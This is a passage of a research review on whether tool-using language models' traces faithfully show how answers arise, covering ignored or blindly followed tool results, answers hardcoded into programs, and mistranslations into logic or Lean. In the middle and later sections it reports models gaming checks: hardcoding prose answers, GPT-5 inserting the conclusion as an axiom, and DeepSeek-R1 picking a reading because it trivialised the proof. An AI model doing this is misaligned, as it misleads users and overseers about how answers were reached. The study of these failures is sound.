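These are shares of wrong answers, so they do not measure how often models ignore tools overall. A model that rightly rejected a faulty program's output would usually appear among the correct answers. The rates therefore do not contradict those of Yang and colleagues, whose tasks were also different. They asked models to evaluate an expression stated in the problem, so a program was unlikely to compute the wrong thing. In competition mathematics, a program may run without errors and still misrepresent the problem,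 so a model has more reason to doubt the result.

Xu, Ji and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by using the model's confidence in the code it had written, measured by the probabilities of its most likely tokens. They prompted the model to trust the tool's result when confidence was high and to rethink the problem when it was low. Average accuracy rose in all eight models, by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

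*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes a milder form of distrust, in which models receive a correct result from Python and then recalculate it by hand. If the model in the seating trace worked out 3 × 6 in prose after receiving 18, its closing sentence could be based on either calculation. The paper's remedy includes inserting a hint that Python's calculations can be trusted. This should reduce wasted work, but presumably also makes the model more likely to use a wrong result such as 22.

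### Calls that confirm and calls that contribute

Even when the result is correct and the model accepts it, the call may have contributed nothing, because the model already had the answer. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, measures this by forcing an answer before the call and comparing it with the answer afterwards:

value of the call = r(answer after) − r(answer before),

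where r is the score that an automatic checker gives an answer. If the model in the seating trace already answers 18 before Python runs, the value is zero and the call only confirmed the answer. The measure also credits the call with any reasoning the model does after it, so it does not isolate the result. And because r depends on correctness, a call that changed one wrong answer to another could also score zero. To measure reliance, an analyst would compare the answers themselves.

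Confirming calls were common in DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images by writing and running code. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph. It ran a program that only reloaded and displayed the photograph, then answered. Guo and colleagues compared each agent with the same agent told not to write code, and with a separate model trained without tools. At least one of these alternatives also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools.

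The next table compares each agent's answers with and without tools on the questions where it called a tool.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Access to tools thus fixed about as many wrong answers as it introduced. But this comparison measures whether the agent needed tools, not whether it used their results. A model that could work out the answer 18 itself may still copy it from Python's output. Guo and colleagues had another model pick out the traces in which the tool supplied new, correct information that the agent used. DeepEyesV2 had also solved 59.7% of the problems in those traces without tools, and Thyme had solved 79.4%.

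Replacing a tool's results directly tests whether the model uses them. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that zoom in on parts of an image, and replaced each close-up with a random piece of the same image. On a set of questions about small details, the accuracy of DeepEyes, the predecessor of DeepEyesV2, went from 83.3% to 83.8%, so the content of its close-ups did not affect its overall score. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 91.1% to 30.4%. Some of that drop occurred because the agent kept requesting close-ups until it reached the call limit, but its accuracy stayed well below normal when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

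Wang, Peng and colleagues also separated the effect of the result from the effect of making a call. At any point in the trace, let g be the probability that the model gives to the correct option minus the probability it gives to the strongest wrong one. Then

effect of the result = g(after the real close-up) − g(after a random one).

The same call comes before both close-ups, so any effect of making the call cancels out. For DeepEyes, g rose by an average of 0.412 after a real close-up and by 0.359 after a random one, so nearly 90% of the rise did not depend on what the tool returned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the effect came from the image. For the seating trace, this method would compare the probability of answering 18 after Python returns 18 with the probability after it returns 22, keeping the program text the same.

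These findings may not fully apply to calculation. A close-up shows part of a picture the model has already seen, but an interpreter can return a value the model could not have worked out, so confirming calls are probably less common when the computation is hard.

### Why following a false result is not good judgement

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) added a condition in which the tool returns no information. They kept the prompt and the available tools the same and changed only the returned results. The tasks were grade-school mathematics with a calculator, and multi-step HotpotQA questions and FEVER fact-checking with a search tool.

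| Task and model | Correct results | No results | False results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The mathematics test was a pilot with 100 problems. Its false calculator shifted whole numbers by about 10% and gave the same false value each time the model repeated a calculation, so repetition did not expose the error.

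The fall from 52% to 14% is strong evidence that the model relies on the tool's results, since false results made it get many questions wrong that it could have answered with no results at all. Following false results is also plainly bad behavior. A grade based only on whether a model follows altered results would give the highest score to a model that reported whatever number the tool returned.

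The seating trace shows why faithfulness and judgement need separate scores. If Python's result changes to 22 and the model reports 22 seats, its trace is faithful at this point because it shows where the answer came from. A model with better judgement might notice that 22 is not a multiple of 6 and run the program again or warn the user. If it then answered 18, it would fail a simple test of reliance, even though its trace might explain why it rejected 22.

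A similar problem affects the edited code traces of Somov and colleagues. If a model answers 8 after the researchers change y from 4 to 7 in the trace, it gives the function's correct output, but the test counts the answer as unfaithful. That scoring is reasonable for a checklist that an expert has deliberately corrected, but when a trace contradicts the code beside it, following the code may be the better choice.

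Signs of doubt in a trace are not enough to identify good judgement. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it hedged more in its first step. The model could sound doubtful and still follow misleading evidence, much like the Qwen reasoning models that noted a conflict and then reported the false number.

The harm also depends on whether the tool keeps returning false results. When only the first search on HotpotQA returned misleading text and later searches worked normally, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, close to its normal 44.8. Replacing the 18 once is therefore a different test from replacing it every time the model reruns the program. After a single replacement, the model can find the error by rerunning the program. If every run returns 22, the test shows whether the model will use its own calculation instead of the tool's result.

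A conflict between the model and the tool does not show which of them is right. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) found that both were wrong in a noticeable share of conflicts. To measure judgement, the analyst therefore needs known correct answers to check whether the model accepts true results and rejects false ones. The analyst can measure reliance without these answers, as long as the result can be changed.

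A solution that relies on a tool is not necessarily well argued, either. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) found that access to a code interpreter raised accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points but lowered the quality of the written reasoning, because models used the interpreter's output in place of an argument. This weakens a proof but does not make it unfaithful, since a model that reports Python's 18 without further explanation has still shown where the number came from.

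Instructions can make models reject more false tool results while still using correct ones. Yang and colleagues told six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls. The models then adopted 30.4% of false code results, down from 40.2%, and their accuracy stayed above 99% when the tool worked properly.

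## Answers worked out in free text before the program runs

A model can also work out the whole answer before it writes any code. In the seating question, it might list the three countries in prose, calculate 3 × 6 = 18, and then write a one-line program, `print(18)`. If Python's output were replaced with 22, the closing sentence might change to 22 as well, which would show that it relied on the output even though Python had done none of the calculation.

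The 18 in `print(18)` is an inherited answer, meaning that the program takes it from the model's free text instead of computing it. If an analyst relabels London as Canada, the full seating program returns 24, but `print(18)` contains no label, count or number of seats to edit. The problem also arises earlier than when a model ignores a tool's result, because the model settles on an answer before the tool runs.

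### Solving before coding

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found reasoning models working out answers in free text when they were supposed to translate scheduling problems and puzzles into programs. They labeled 160 pieces of reasoning by hand and found that fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's dealt mainly with the code. In the rest, the model searched for the solution itself, and sometimes it then wrote that solution into the program without constraints or search. A user cannot verify such a program, even if its answer is right.

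In a larger study that followed in November 2026, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 problems from each of four datasets. All were constraint satisfaction problems, where the task is to find values that obey a set of rules. In Calendar Scheduling, the model must find a time when everyone is free, and in Meeting Planning, it must plan a route around a city to meet as many friends as possible. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles about, for example, who lives in which house, and in BlocksWorld the model must find a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.

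The models wrote either ordinary Python, which had to include its own search, or a formal statement of the problem for a solver, which did the search. The formal language was PDDL (a planning language) for BlocksWorld and Z3 for the other three datasets. The Python and Z3 prompts included an instruction to let the program solve the problem instead of solving it in prose. GPT-OSS and Qwen attempted every problem in both kinds of language, and DeepSeek used only one, for a total of 2,000 attempts.

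Amonkar and colleagues define solver-like behavior as free text that assigns, tests or rules out values of the unknowns that make up the answer. Ruling out every slot before 11:30 because someone is busy would count. Converting the times to minutes or planning the code would not. The solver-like ratio is

characters in solver-like paragraphs / all characters in the reasoning before the program.

Another model, Gemma 4 31B, labeled the paragraphs and classified the programs, and one of the researchers provided all the human labels used to check it. The researcher labeled 110 paragraphs without seeing Gemma's labels, and the two agreed on 103 (94%). For the programs, the researcher agreed with 38 of 40 of Gemma's labels but saw its evidence first, which may have raised the agreement.

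Solving appeared in 85% of the attempts and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of attempts, the solver-like paragraphs alone stated a complete answer. Larger problems often led to more solving. On Meeting Planning, average solving rose from 3,873 tokens for the smallest third of the problems to 10,971 for the largest third. The models also tended to do more solving when writing Python than when writing Z3. The difference was biggest on Meeting Planning, where a Python program has to search through the possible orders of visits but a Z3 solver finds the order itself.

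Free text before a program may choose an approach rather than work out the answer. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes models that find an approach to a mathematical problem in text and then have an interpreter do the intricate algebra. That text does not duplicate the interpreter's work, because Python cannot choose the approach.

Conversely, a model can solve the problem inside the program text, where an analyst who examined only the text before the program would miss it. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found that coding agents sometimes solve a problem in comments before writing the code. For one problem, a Qwen model wrote a 35-line Java solution with 3,439 lines of comments.

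### Hardcoded, partly fixed, steered and independent programs

Amonkar and colleagues took the 1,791 programs that ran and sorted them into four classes by how much each one drew from the model's prose. The last column covers only the cases where the model had reached a complete but wrong answer in prose.

| Class | What the program does | Programs | Correct when the prose answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
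| Hardcoded | Prints an answer it does not compute | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Computes the answer, but with some decisions from the prose written into the code | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Searches, but with an order or tie-break chosen to return the prose answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Searches under all the constraints | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

Meeting Planning has examples of the first three. In a hardcoded program, GPT-OSS had already worked out when to leave Nob Hill to meet Robert, and the code just printed the finished schedule. In a partly fixed one, the model had already set the meeting with Barbara at one hour, and the code only added up the times. A steered program by Qwen searched every departure and meeting time, but ranked them by a rule the model had chosen to produce its expected schedule. All three programs gave correct answers.

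For the seating question, `print(18)` is hardcoded, and `print(3 * (8 - 2))` is partly fixed because the model counted the countries in prose. There is no obvious equivalent of steering, since the question has only one right answer. The full seating program would presumably count as independent, although it needs six labels from the model's memory. The study's problems supplied the facts a program needed, so it did not have to consider whether a program that relies on recalled facts is independent.

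In total, 163 of the 1,791 programs, or 9%, inherited all or part of an answer. All 47 hardcoded programs came from GPT-OSS, 40 on Meeting Planning and seven on BlocksWorld, both in Python. The overall rate of hardcoding is therefore a poor guide to how often another model would hardcode answers.

The zero in the table is nearly true by definition, since a program that prints a wrong answer is wrong. The error rate of the prose answers is more informative. They were wrong for 19 of the 45 hardcoded programs where the researchers could check them (42%), compared with 13% of GPT-OSS's complete prose answers overall. Most of these programs came from one difficult dataset, so hardcoding may not be linked to errors in general, but in these cases the model skipped the search on problems where its prose answers were often wrong.

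The other 26 hardcoded programs gave correct answers, so the usual check of the output cannot distinguish them from programs that searched. When the prose answer was right, programs in every class were correct at least 93% of the time.

### How independent is an independent program?

Running a search corrected some mistakes. After the model had reached a wrong answer in prose, 32% of the 84 independent programs gave the right answer, but 44% (37 programs) printed the same wrong answer as the prose.

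The 32% may also be too high. On Meeting Planning, the judge that extracted the prose answer sometimes merged two tentative schedules into one. It could therefore record a wrong answer where the model had found a right one, making a correct program look like a recovery. This is unlikely to explain the 37 matches, because a merged schedule would rarely equal a program's output.

A shared misreading of the question could explain the matches. If the model took the seating question to be about cities, it would get 36 both in prose and from its program. The program would be independent by the study's definition, since it did its own counting and arithmetic, but both calculations would start from the same misreading.

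Another possibility, which Amonkar and colleagues raise, is that the judge missed subtler forms of inheritance. A human checked ten programs that the judge had labeled independent and agreed with all ten, but ten is too few to rule this out.

One of their examples shows how a program could subtly inherit an answer worked out in prose. A calendar problem says that Frank does not want to meet after 9:30, and GPT-OSS did not resolve whether this limited the start of the meeting or the end. It found in prose that only 9:00 to 9:30 suited everyone. After noting this result, it made the program require an end by 9:30, "to be safe". The judge labeled the program independent because it searched all the slots. The constraint did not change the answer here, since the other reading also gives 9:00. On a different problem, a constraint chosen this way could restrict the search to the prose answer while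 looking ordinary in the code.

"Independent" describes only how the program gets its answer. Independent programs printed the same answer as the prose in 1,027 of 1,174 cases (88%). This is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who read the question separately, because the program and the prose are more likely to share a misreading.

A more direct test, which Amonkar and colleagues did not try, would be to change the answer in the prose before the model writes the program. If the program's output changed to match, the model would have carried the answer from the prose into the program in some form, whatever the code looked like.

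### Redundancy and inheritance

When a model solves a problem in prose and then writes a program that solves it again, the prose is redundant. It uses extra time and tokens but does not lower process faithfulness, because the executed steps still produce the answer in the way the trace shows. Once the program is written, deleting the prose would not change the result Python returns.

Inheritance lowers process faithfulness. With `print(18)`, the answer comes from generated text, so running the program doesn't show how the model reached it. The full trace includes the calculation in prose, but the model might have reached 18 in another way. The trace is therefore no more reliable than an ordinary chain of thought as an account of the model's reasoning, even though it contains a program that ran correctly.

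When free text settles only part of a program, the loss of faithfulness is limited to the decisions made in that text. In `print(3 * (8 - 2))`, Python computes the subtraction and the multiplication, but the 3 comes from the prose. Some reliance on the prose is unavoidable. For example, PDDL cannot express certain numerical rules about blocks, so the model has to work out what they imply and write the result into the program.

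The amount of solving is a poor measure of this loss. DeepSeek used an average of 6,123 tokens per attempt on solving and hardcoded no answers, while GPT-OSS used 575 and produced all 47 hardcoded programs. A faithfulness score that penalized solver-like tokens would wrongly rank DeepSeek as more prone to hardcoding than GPT-OSS.

The amount of solving also had no detectable effect on accuracy. When Amonkar and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, a 10-point increase in the solver-like ratio was associated with a 0.7-point change in accuracy (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.2). Attempts with no solving were less often correct, mostly because more of their programs crashed, so working through a problem might help a model write code that runs.

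### Hiding the values until run time

Amonkar and colleagues wrote two prompts that warned models not to solve the problem in prose, but each lowered the solver-like ratio by only about a quarter. On Meeting Planning, the number of hardcoded programs from GPT-OSS fell from 40 to 0 with one prompt and 1 with the other, while the number of partly fixed programs went from 11 to 15 and 7, respectively. The model stopped printing finished schedules, but it often still followed a visit order it had chosen in prose.

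They also tried withholding the information the model would need to solve the problem by replacing names, days, times and other values with placeholders. A calendar problem might say that Person2 has a meeting on Day1 from T3 to T2. The numbering was random, so T3 could be earlier than T2. The model had to write a program using these placeholders, and the program received the real values only when it ran.

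With placeholders, solver-like tokens fell by 97%, from an average of 2,820 per problem to 78, and the share of attempts with any solving fell from 94% to 15%. Accuracy may have improved, with an estimated gain of 2.6 points (confidence interval −0.5 to 5.9). The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, from 66% to 82%. Of the 28 problems there that went from wrong to right, 13 had an original program that contained something carried over from the prose.

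In an earlier paper, *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems*, Gaur and Saunshi (2023) replaced the numbers in arithmetic problems with symbols, so that the answer was an expression. They then measured whether the expression agreed with the model's numerical answer to the original problem. For the seating question, the expression might be c × (s − r), for c countries, s seats and r reserved seats. If the two agree, the expression could explain the 18, but the model may have reached that number separately. Supplying the values at run time rules that out, because the program has to compute the answer from them.

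Placeholders are a remedy, but they also provide a test of whether the models needed their prose solutions. Accuracy did not collapse when the values disappeared, which supports the view that most of the solving in prose was redundant. An analyst could also run one program with several sets of values and check each answer, which would expose a program that worked only for the original numbers.

But the test covers only the new program, not the one in the original trace. A model that writes a sound program when the values are hidden may still hardcode the answer when they are visible. To check whether a particular program took its answer from the free text, the analyst has to inspect that program or change its inputs and rerun it.

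Placeholders also work only if the model can write the program without knowing what the values are. Amonkar and colleagues used them on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning, where the values are easy to separate from the structure of the problem, but not on ZebraLogic or BlocksWorld. Even with placeholders, a model could still decide before the program runs, for example, to visit Person2 first.

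Hiding the input values only partly works for the seating question. Replacing 8 and 2 with SEATS and STAFF would rule out `print(18)`, but the model could still count the countries in prose and write `print(3 * (SEATS - STAFF))`. Hiding the cities as well would prevent that, but then the model couldn't tell which country each city is in. The program would have to get the countries at run time from a table or another model call, and if it used a model call, the country labels would still be generated steps.

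### Models that hide their reasoning

Measuring solver-like behavior requires the full text of a model's reasoning, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not provide. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, a separate model writes the summary users see, and no setting returns the original. Many recent Anthropic models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for a summary. OpenAI offers only an optional summary, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. Amonkar and colleagues left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini for this reason.

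A summary of a model's reasoning can show that the model solved a problem there. In Anthropic's example, the summary includes the steps for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 and the answer, 21. But a summary doesn't preserve the share of the reasoning spent on solving, and if it includes no solving, the model that wrote it may have left that out. Developers can see the total number of reasoning tokens, but this doesn't show how much of the reasoning was solving. With placeholders, Qwen's reasoning grew by 54% even though it contained almost no solving.

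Outsiders can still look for a hardcoded answer in the program a closed model writes. Where the problem allows it, they can also prevent hardcoding by using placeholders, which does not require access to the reasoning.

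## Faithful execution of an unfaithful translation

A program can compute its own answer and still answer the wrong question. In the seating question, a model might take "2 of them reserved for staff" to mean two seats in the whole room and write `countries * 8 - 2`. Python counts three countries and returns 3 × 8 − 2 = 22. The answer isn't copied from the model's prose, and every operation runs as shown, but only 18 seats are open to members.

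A wrong program can also return the right answer. Suppose the model counts the 6 cities, halves the total, and multiplies by the 6 open seats at a table. Python computes 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and then 3 × 6 = 18. The answer is correct only because the list contains two cities per country. If the question also listed Manchester, the correct answer would still be 18, but this program would return 21.

### Four combinations

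Process faithfulness and translation fidelity can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| Does the program mean what the question means? | Does the answer come from running it? | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Python computes 3 × (8 − 2), and the model reports the result | 18 |
| Yes | No | Python returns 18, but the model reports a number it reached by a bypass | 24 |
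| No | Yes | Python computes 3 × 8 − 2, and the model reports the result | 22 |
| No | No | Python returns 22, but the model reports a number it reached by a bypass | 18 |

The trace in the last row has both faults and still gives the right answer, 18. That answer could appear in any row, since a bypass can lead to the correct number and the program that halves the cities belongs in the third row. A correct answer therefore does not show that a trace has either property.

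*Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning with a logic solver, found two kinds of fault. Some translations added assumptions that were not in the legal text, such as obligations that continue after a contract ends. In other cases, models reported, as if from the solver, that one statement followed from or contradicted another, but running the code gave "neutral". Readers can detect the second fault from the log, but they have to compare the program with the text to find an added assumption.

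### Does a mistranslation make the trace unfaithful?

*Logic-LM* (2023) guarantees faithfulness only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Taken literally, this guarantee does not cover the trace that ends in 22.

There is a reasonable case for that view. Someone who asks about seats wants to know how the system got from their question to its answer. If the program answers a different question, the account fails at its first step. A user who can't read the program may also trust the answer because a solver was involved, which makes the error more harmful than the same mistake in prose.

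The opposing view is that the trace is a true account of a wrong method. The line `countries * 8 - 2` produced the 22, and a reader can find the mistake there. This agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that a faithful explanation of a mistake contains the mistake. *Logic-LM* describes reasoning as unfaithful when the conclusion does not follow from the chain before it. The 22 does follow from the program, so by that standard the guarantee holds even when the formulation is wrong.

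The guarantee holds only if the solver runs. When the solver could not read a formulation, *Logic-LM* fell back on ordinary chain-of-thought. On AR-LSAT, a set of questions from the US law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulations ran at the first attempt, so about two thirds of the answers came without the guarantee. The solver's result must also reach the user intact, but for some problems a language model turned that result into the final answer.

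The second view is more useful for grading. If a single score fell both for poor translation and for poor use of the solver's result, a developer could not tell which to improve. A mistranslation can still make part of a trace unfaithful. For example, the comment "subtract 2 seats per table" is unfaithful when the code below it is `countries * 8 - 2`, which subtracts 2 only once.

A model may also choose a translation because of the answer it leads to. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this in 303 logic problems. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate English premises into axioms for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and then prove or disprove a conclusion. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from the axioms but not that the axioms match the English. When the models wrote the axioms and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic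 cheating, and the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

The results were worse when the models had to settle on the axioms before starting the proof. GPT-5 added new axioms at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 changed its axioms only twice, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start. One problem depended on treating a win at a place as a win at the event held there, though no premise stated that link. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and it then used that reading.

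An axiom that restates the conclusion is the formal equivalent of `print(18)`. Translation fidelity and process faithfulness are therefore separate properties, but they can fail for the same reason. Comparing the two stages revealed GPT-5's additions but could not reveal DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, because the same faulty axioms appeared in both stages.

### Why translation fidelity is hard to define

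A natural definition calls a formal statement faithful if it holds exactly when the original sentence is true. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, that faithfulness in this sense also depends on the symbols available, the meaning assigned to each symbol, and the background assumptions. For example, a variable called `n` in a program has no specific meaning until someone specifies that it is the number of countries.

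Their example is "Every student passed some exam." A translator could treat passing as a relation between a student and an exam, or use a single property, "passed some exam", with no separate term for exams. A translator could also introduce grades and write that each student got a sufficient grade in some exam. All three translations are acceptable for the sentence alone, but the second could not express which exam a student passed if a later sentence mentioned it. An evaluator who compared the formulas directly could mistake these choices of vocabulary for errors.

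Background assumptions matter for the seating question too, since neither the question nor the program text settles which Dover is on the list.

Sometimes the sentence being translated has more than one reading. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, therefore ask for a faithful translation rather than the single authoritative one. They translate English statements about what Java code should do into statements that a program can test. Other systems often resolve an ambiguity by choosing the reading that makes the statement true of the code. That may suit someone documenting working code, but it can hide a bug from someone who wrote the statement as a test.

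The tool Monty keeps the most likely translation that the code satisfies and the most likely one that it violates. It then finds a concrete case where the two differ and asks the programmer which outcome is right. For example, both readings of "2 of them reserved" leave 6 open seats when there is one table, but with two tables one reading leaves 12 and the other 14, so the user's answer would show which reading is right.

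Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, try to allow for several acceptable translations in a formal definition. A candidate F is ε-faithful if

Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε,

where I is a translation drawn at random from those that competent mathematicians would accept, T is the background theory, and T ⊢ F ↔ I means that T can prove F and I equivalent. The number ε is the permitted share of acceptable translations to which F is not provably equivalent.

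This definition can accept mistranslations of true statements, because if T can prove both F and I, it can also prove them equivalent, even if they are about different things. Mohammad and Sheikh give the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. Reversing two quantifiers in the translation leaves only the claim that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since the second point can be the same as the first. They rightly call it a mistranslation, but it is provably equivalent to the real theorem and so meets the definition. Their practical method limits the prover to 30 seconds per attempt, which partly avoids the problem because the prover will not quickly derive a difficult theorem from a trivial one.

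The seating programs raise the same issue. Proving that 3 × (8 − 2) equals (6 ÷ 2) × 6 does not show that both expressions count the open seats. An analyst can tell the programs apart by comparing their results on many lists of cities rather than one.

### References, answers and model judges

The most direct measurement compares a translation with an expert's reference translation. Comparing the text is easy but penalizes harmless differences in wording. Proving logical equivalence avoids this problem but first requires matching the symbols in the two formulas. Brunello and colleagues recommend giving every system the same symbols, with their meanings, and then testing for equivalence.

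Reference translations can also be wrong. Members of the same group had earlier found many ambiguous or incorrect translations in parts of two standard datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, enough to distort the scores of models tested on them. FOLIO had these problems even though experts wrote its translations and a theorem prover had checked that they gave the expected conclusions.

Checking the answer takes less work than checking the translation. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) describes the usual practice of reporting two figures, the share of formal statements that run and the accuracy of those that do. These figures separate syntax errors from most errors of meaning, but a wrong translation can still lead to the right answer. Questions about whether a conclusion follows have only two or three possible answers, so this can easily happen by luck.

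Error messages mainly raise the share of formulations that run. When *Logic-LM* used them to repair GPT-4's formulations on FOLIO, that share rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among those that ran went from 80.4% to 79.9%. A solver can report a missing bracket, but it can't detect that a model has confused "above" with "below", as GPT-4 did in one case.

Evaluators can also ask a language model to judge the translation, or have one translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. Mohammad and Sheikh tested these methods on roughly 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, some of which they had altered by fixed rules. They set each method to wrongly flag about 3% of faithful translations. A model judge detected 63.3% of the altered pairs, and back-translation detected 58.9%. Checking that the Lean statement was well formed detected only 11.4%.

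Their own method detected 89.6%. It generates statements that should or should not follow from the original, and tests whether they follow from the translation. For the seating question, one such statement might be that two countries would have 12 open seats. The method was weakest on changes to the type of a number or other object, of which it detected 66% and the judge detected 42%.

Mistranslations are common enough for these detection rates to matter. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. Typical faults included reversed quantifiers and dropped conditions. The figure covers one system on a difficult subject, so it does not give the error rate for short word problems.

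Judges can miss translation errors that are visible in the translator's reasoning. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, the question concerned a design by Max, but DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, did not detect the change, even though DeepSeek-R1 had written out this reading in its reasoning.

### Matching phrases with code

A single verdict on a translation also does not show which part is wrong. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FaithAlign, a set of 460 mathematical translations in which experts linked phrases of the original to pieces of Lean code. Each link is labeled faithful or unfaithful. Phrases with no counterpart in the code also get a label, because only some omissions matter.

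For the program that returns 22, an annotator might link "one table of 8 seats" to `countries * 8` and label it faithful, then link "2 of them reserved for staff" to `- 2` and label it unfaithful. The labels show that only the subtraction needs correcting.

FaithAlign has 4,982 links, 750 of them unfaithful. Feng and colleagues asked eight models to find and label the links. GPT-6 Astra located defects best, but with an F1 of only 47.8%. Its overall verdicts were much better, with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, because finding one defect is enough to reject a translation. It found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in just 4.5% of those with two or more defects. A developer who fixed only the defects it reported would often be left with a faulty translation.

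Human labels are not completely stable either. After a second expert reviewed every item, the final annotations overlapped with the first versions by 81.9%.

Feng and colleagues also made a version with 146 items that left out the surrounding text and unstated assumptions. In 85 of these, the remaining material allowed both a faithful and an unfaithful reading, so the right verdict was "undecidable". Astra gave that verdict only 28.2% of the time. When given the context for each reading, it judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. It could apply a given interpretation, but often chose one without flagging the choice when the context was missing.

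Missing context can mislead experts as well. One textbook defines the symbol F as either the real or the complex numbers, but the statement of a later theorem does not repeat this definition. An expert-curated dataset contained a translation of the theorem that covered only the complex numbers, and other experts later corrected it.

### Changing a step from true to false

Evaluations that use references or judges usually test translations of correct statements. A translator used to check reasoning also has to preserve mistakes, since a checker can't detect an error that the translation has removed. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making true statements false and translating both versions.

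Human experts had marked 1,179 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level, as free of errors. GPT-5.2 divided these solutions into steps and identified the earlier steps that each one needed, which gave 12,784 checkable steps. It then changed each step slightly to make it false. Three models judged 97.8% of the changes effective, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments in 95.9% of a sample of 219.

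Eight systems translated every original and altered step into Lean. Four were small models trained for this task (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun), and four were general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus). A separate model then tried to prove each Lean statement and its negation, and Lean checked the proofs.

Cornish and colleagues distinguish three ways for a translation to be unfaithful, apart from producing no usable Lean at all:

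- **Error induction:** a valid step becomes a false formal statement.
- **Silent correction:** an invalid step becomes a true formal statement.
- **Semantic drift:** the formal statement has the right truth value but a different meaning.

The first two can be detected with proofs. If N is the number of original steps, the benchmark calculates three rates:

- FNR, the false negative rate, is the number of original steps whose translations the prover refutes, divided by N.
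- FPR, the false positive rate, is the number of altered steps whose translations the prover proves, divided by N.
- AFFR, the autoformalization failure rate, is the number of original and altered steps with no usable translation, divided by 2N.

Together they give a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations:

½ FNR + ½ FPR + AFFR.

FNR and FPR are halved because each covers only half of the 2N translations, while AFFR covers all of them. Suppose a system translates 100 original steps and 100 altered ones. The prover refutes 10 of the original steps and proves 30 of the altered ones, and 20 of the 200 translations are unusable. The bound is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.30, which matches 60 failures in 200 translations.

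### Silent correction

All four specialized systems often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel was the best at preserving valid steps, with the lowest FNR overall, but it also had the highest FPR on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues found that the specialized systems best at preserving valid steps were also the most likely to repair invalid ones. They suggest that training a system to produce provable statements teaches it to correct errors as it translates.

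Part of this pattern arises because a system that produces no usable Lean for an altered step cannot silently correct it, so frequent failures keep a weak system's FPR down. Goedel failed less often than the other three, so it had more opportunities to correct errors. The training explanation may still be right, but comparing FPR only among usable translations would test it more fairly.

Some translations corrected the error. One altered step claimed that 2 × 54 = 118, and StepFun wrote a Lean statement with the correct value, 108. Other translations made the false claim provable without correcting it. In one problem, x was a real number with 3ˣ = 5, and the altered step claimed that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 instead of 45. Kimina changed x to a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so Lean accepted the false conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 once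 added a false equation as a premise and then proved the equation from that premise.

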